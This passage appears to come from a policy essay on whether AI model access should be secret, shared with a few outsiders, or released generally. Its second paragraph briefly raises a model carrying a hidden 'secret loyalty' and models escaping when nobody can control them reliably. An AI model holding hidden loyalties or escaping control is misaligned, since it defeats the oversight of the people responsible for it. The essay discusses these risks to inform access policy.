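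Zuckerberg also recommends more humility about biology than about hacking. Wroe takes this exception as a sign that the whole strategy is unreliable. That inference is hasty, because a balance of power could work where people can install a defence in a day and fail where installing one takes years. But the exception means that giving everyone access can't be a general rule.

For AI research, the outsiders who matter most are the few who can understand the work. With a comparable model, they might detect a secret loyalty in a company's next model, so k could be fairly high. But sharing the same ability with competing developers might speed up a race, and if nobody can yet control the models reliably, each additional project adds another chance for a model to escape. On the invented figures, this would favour giving access to between five and 11 well-chosen outsiders over either secrecy or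 general release.
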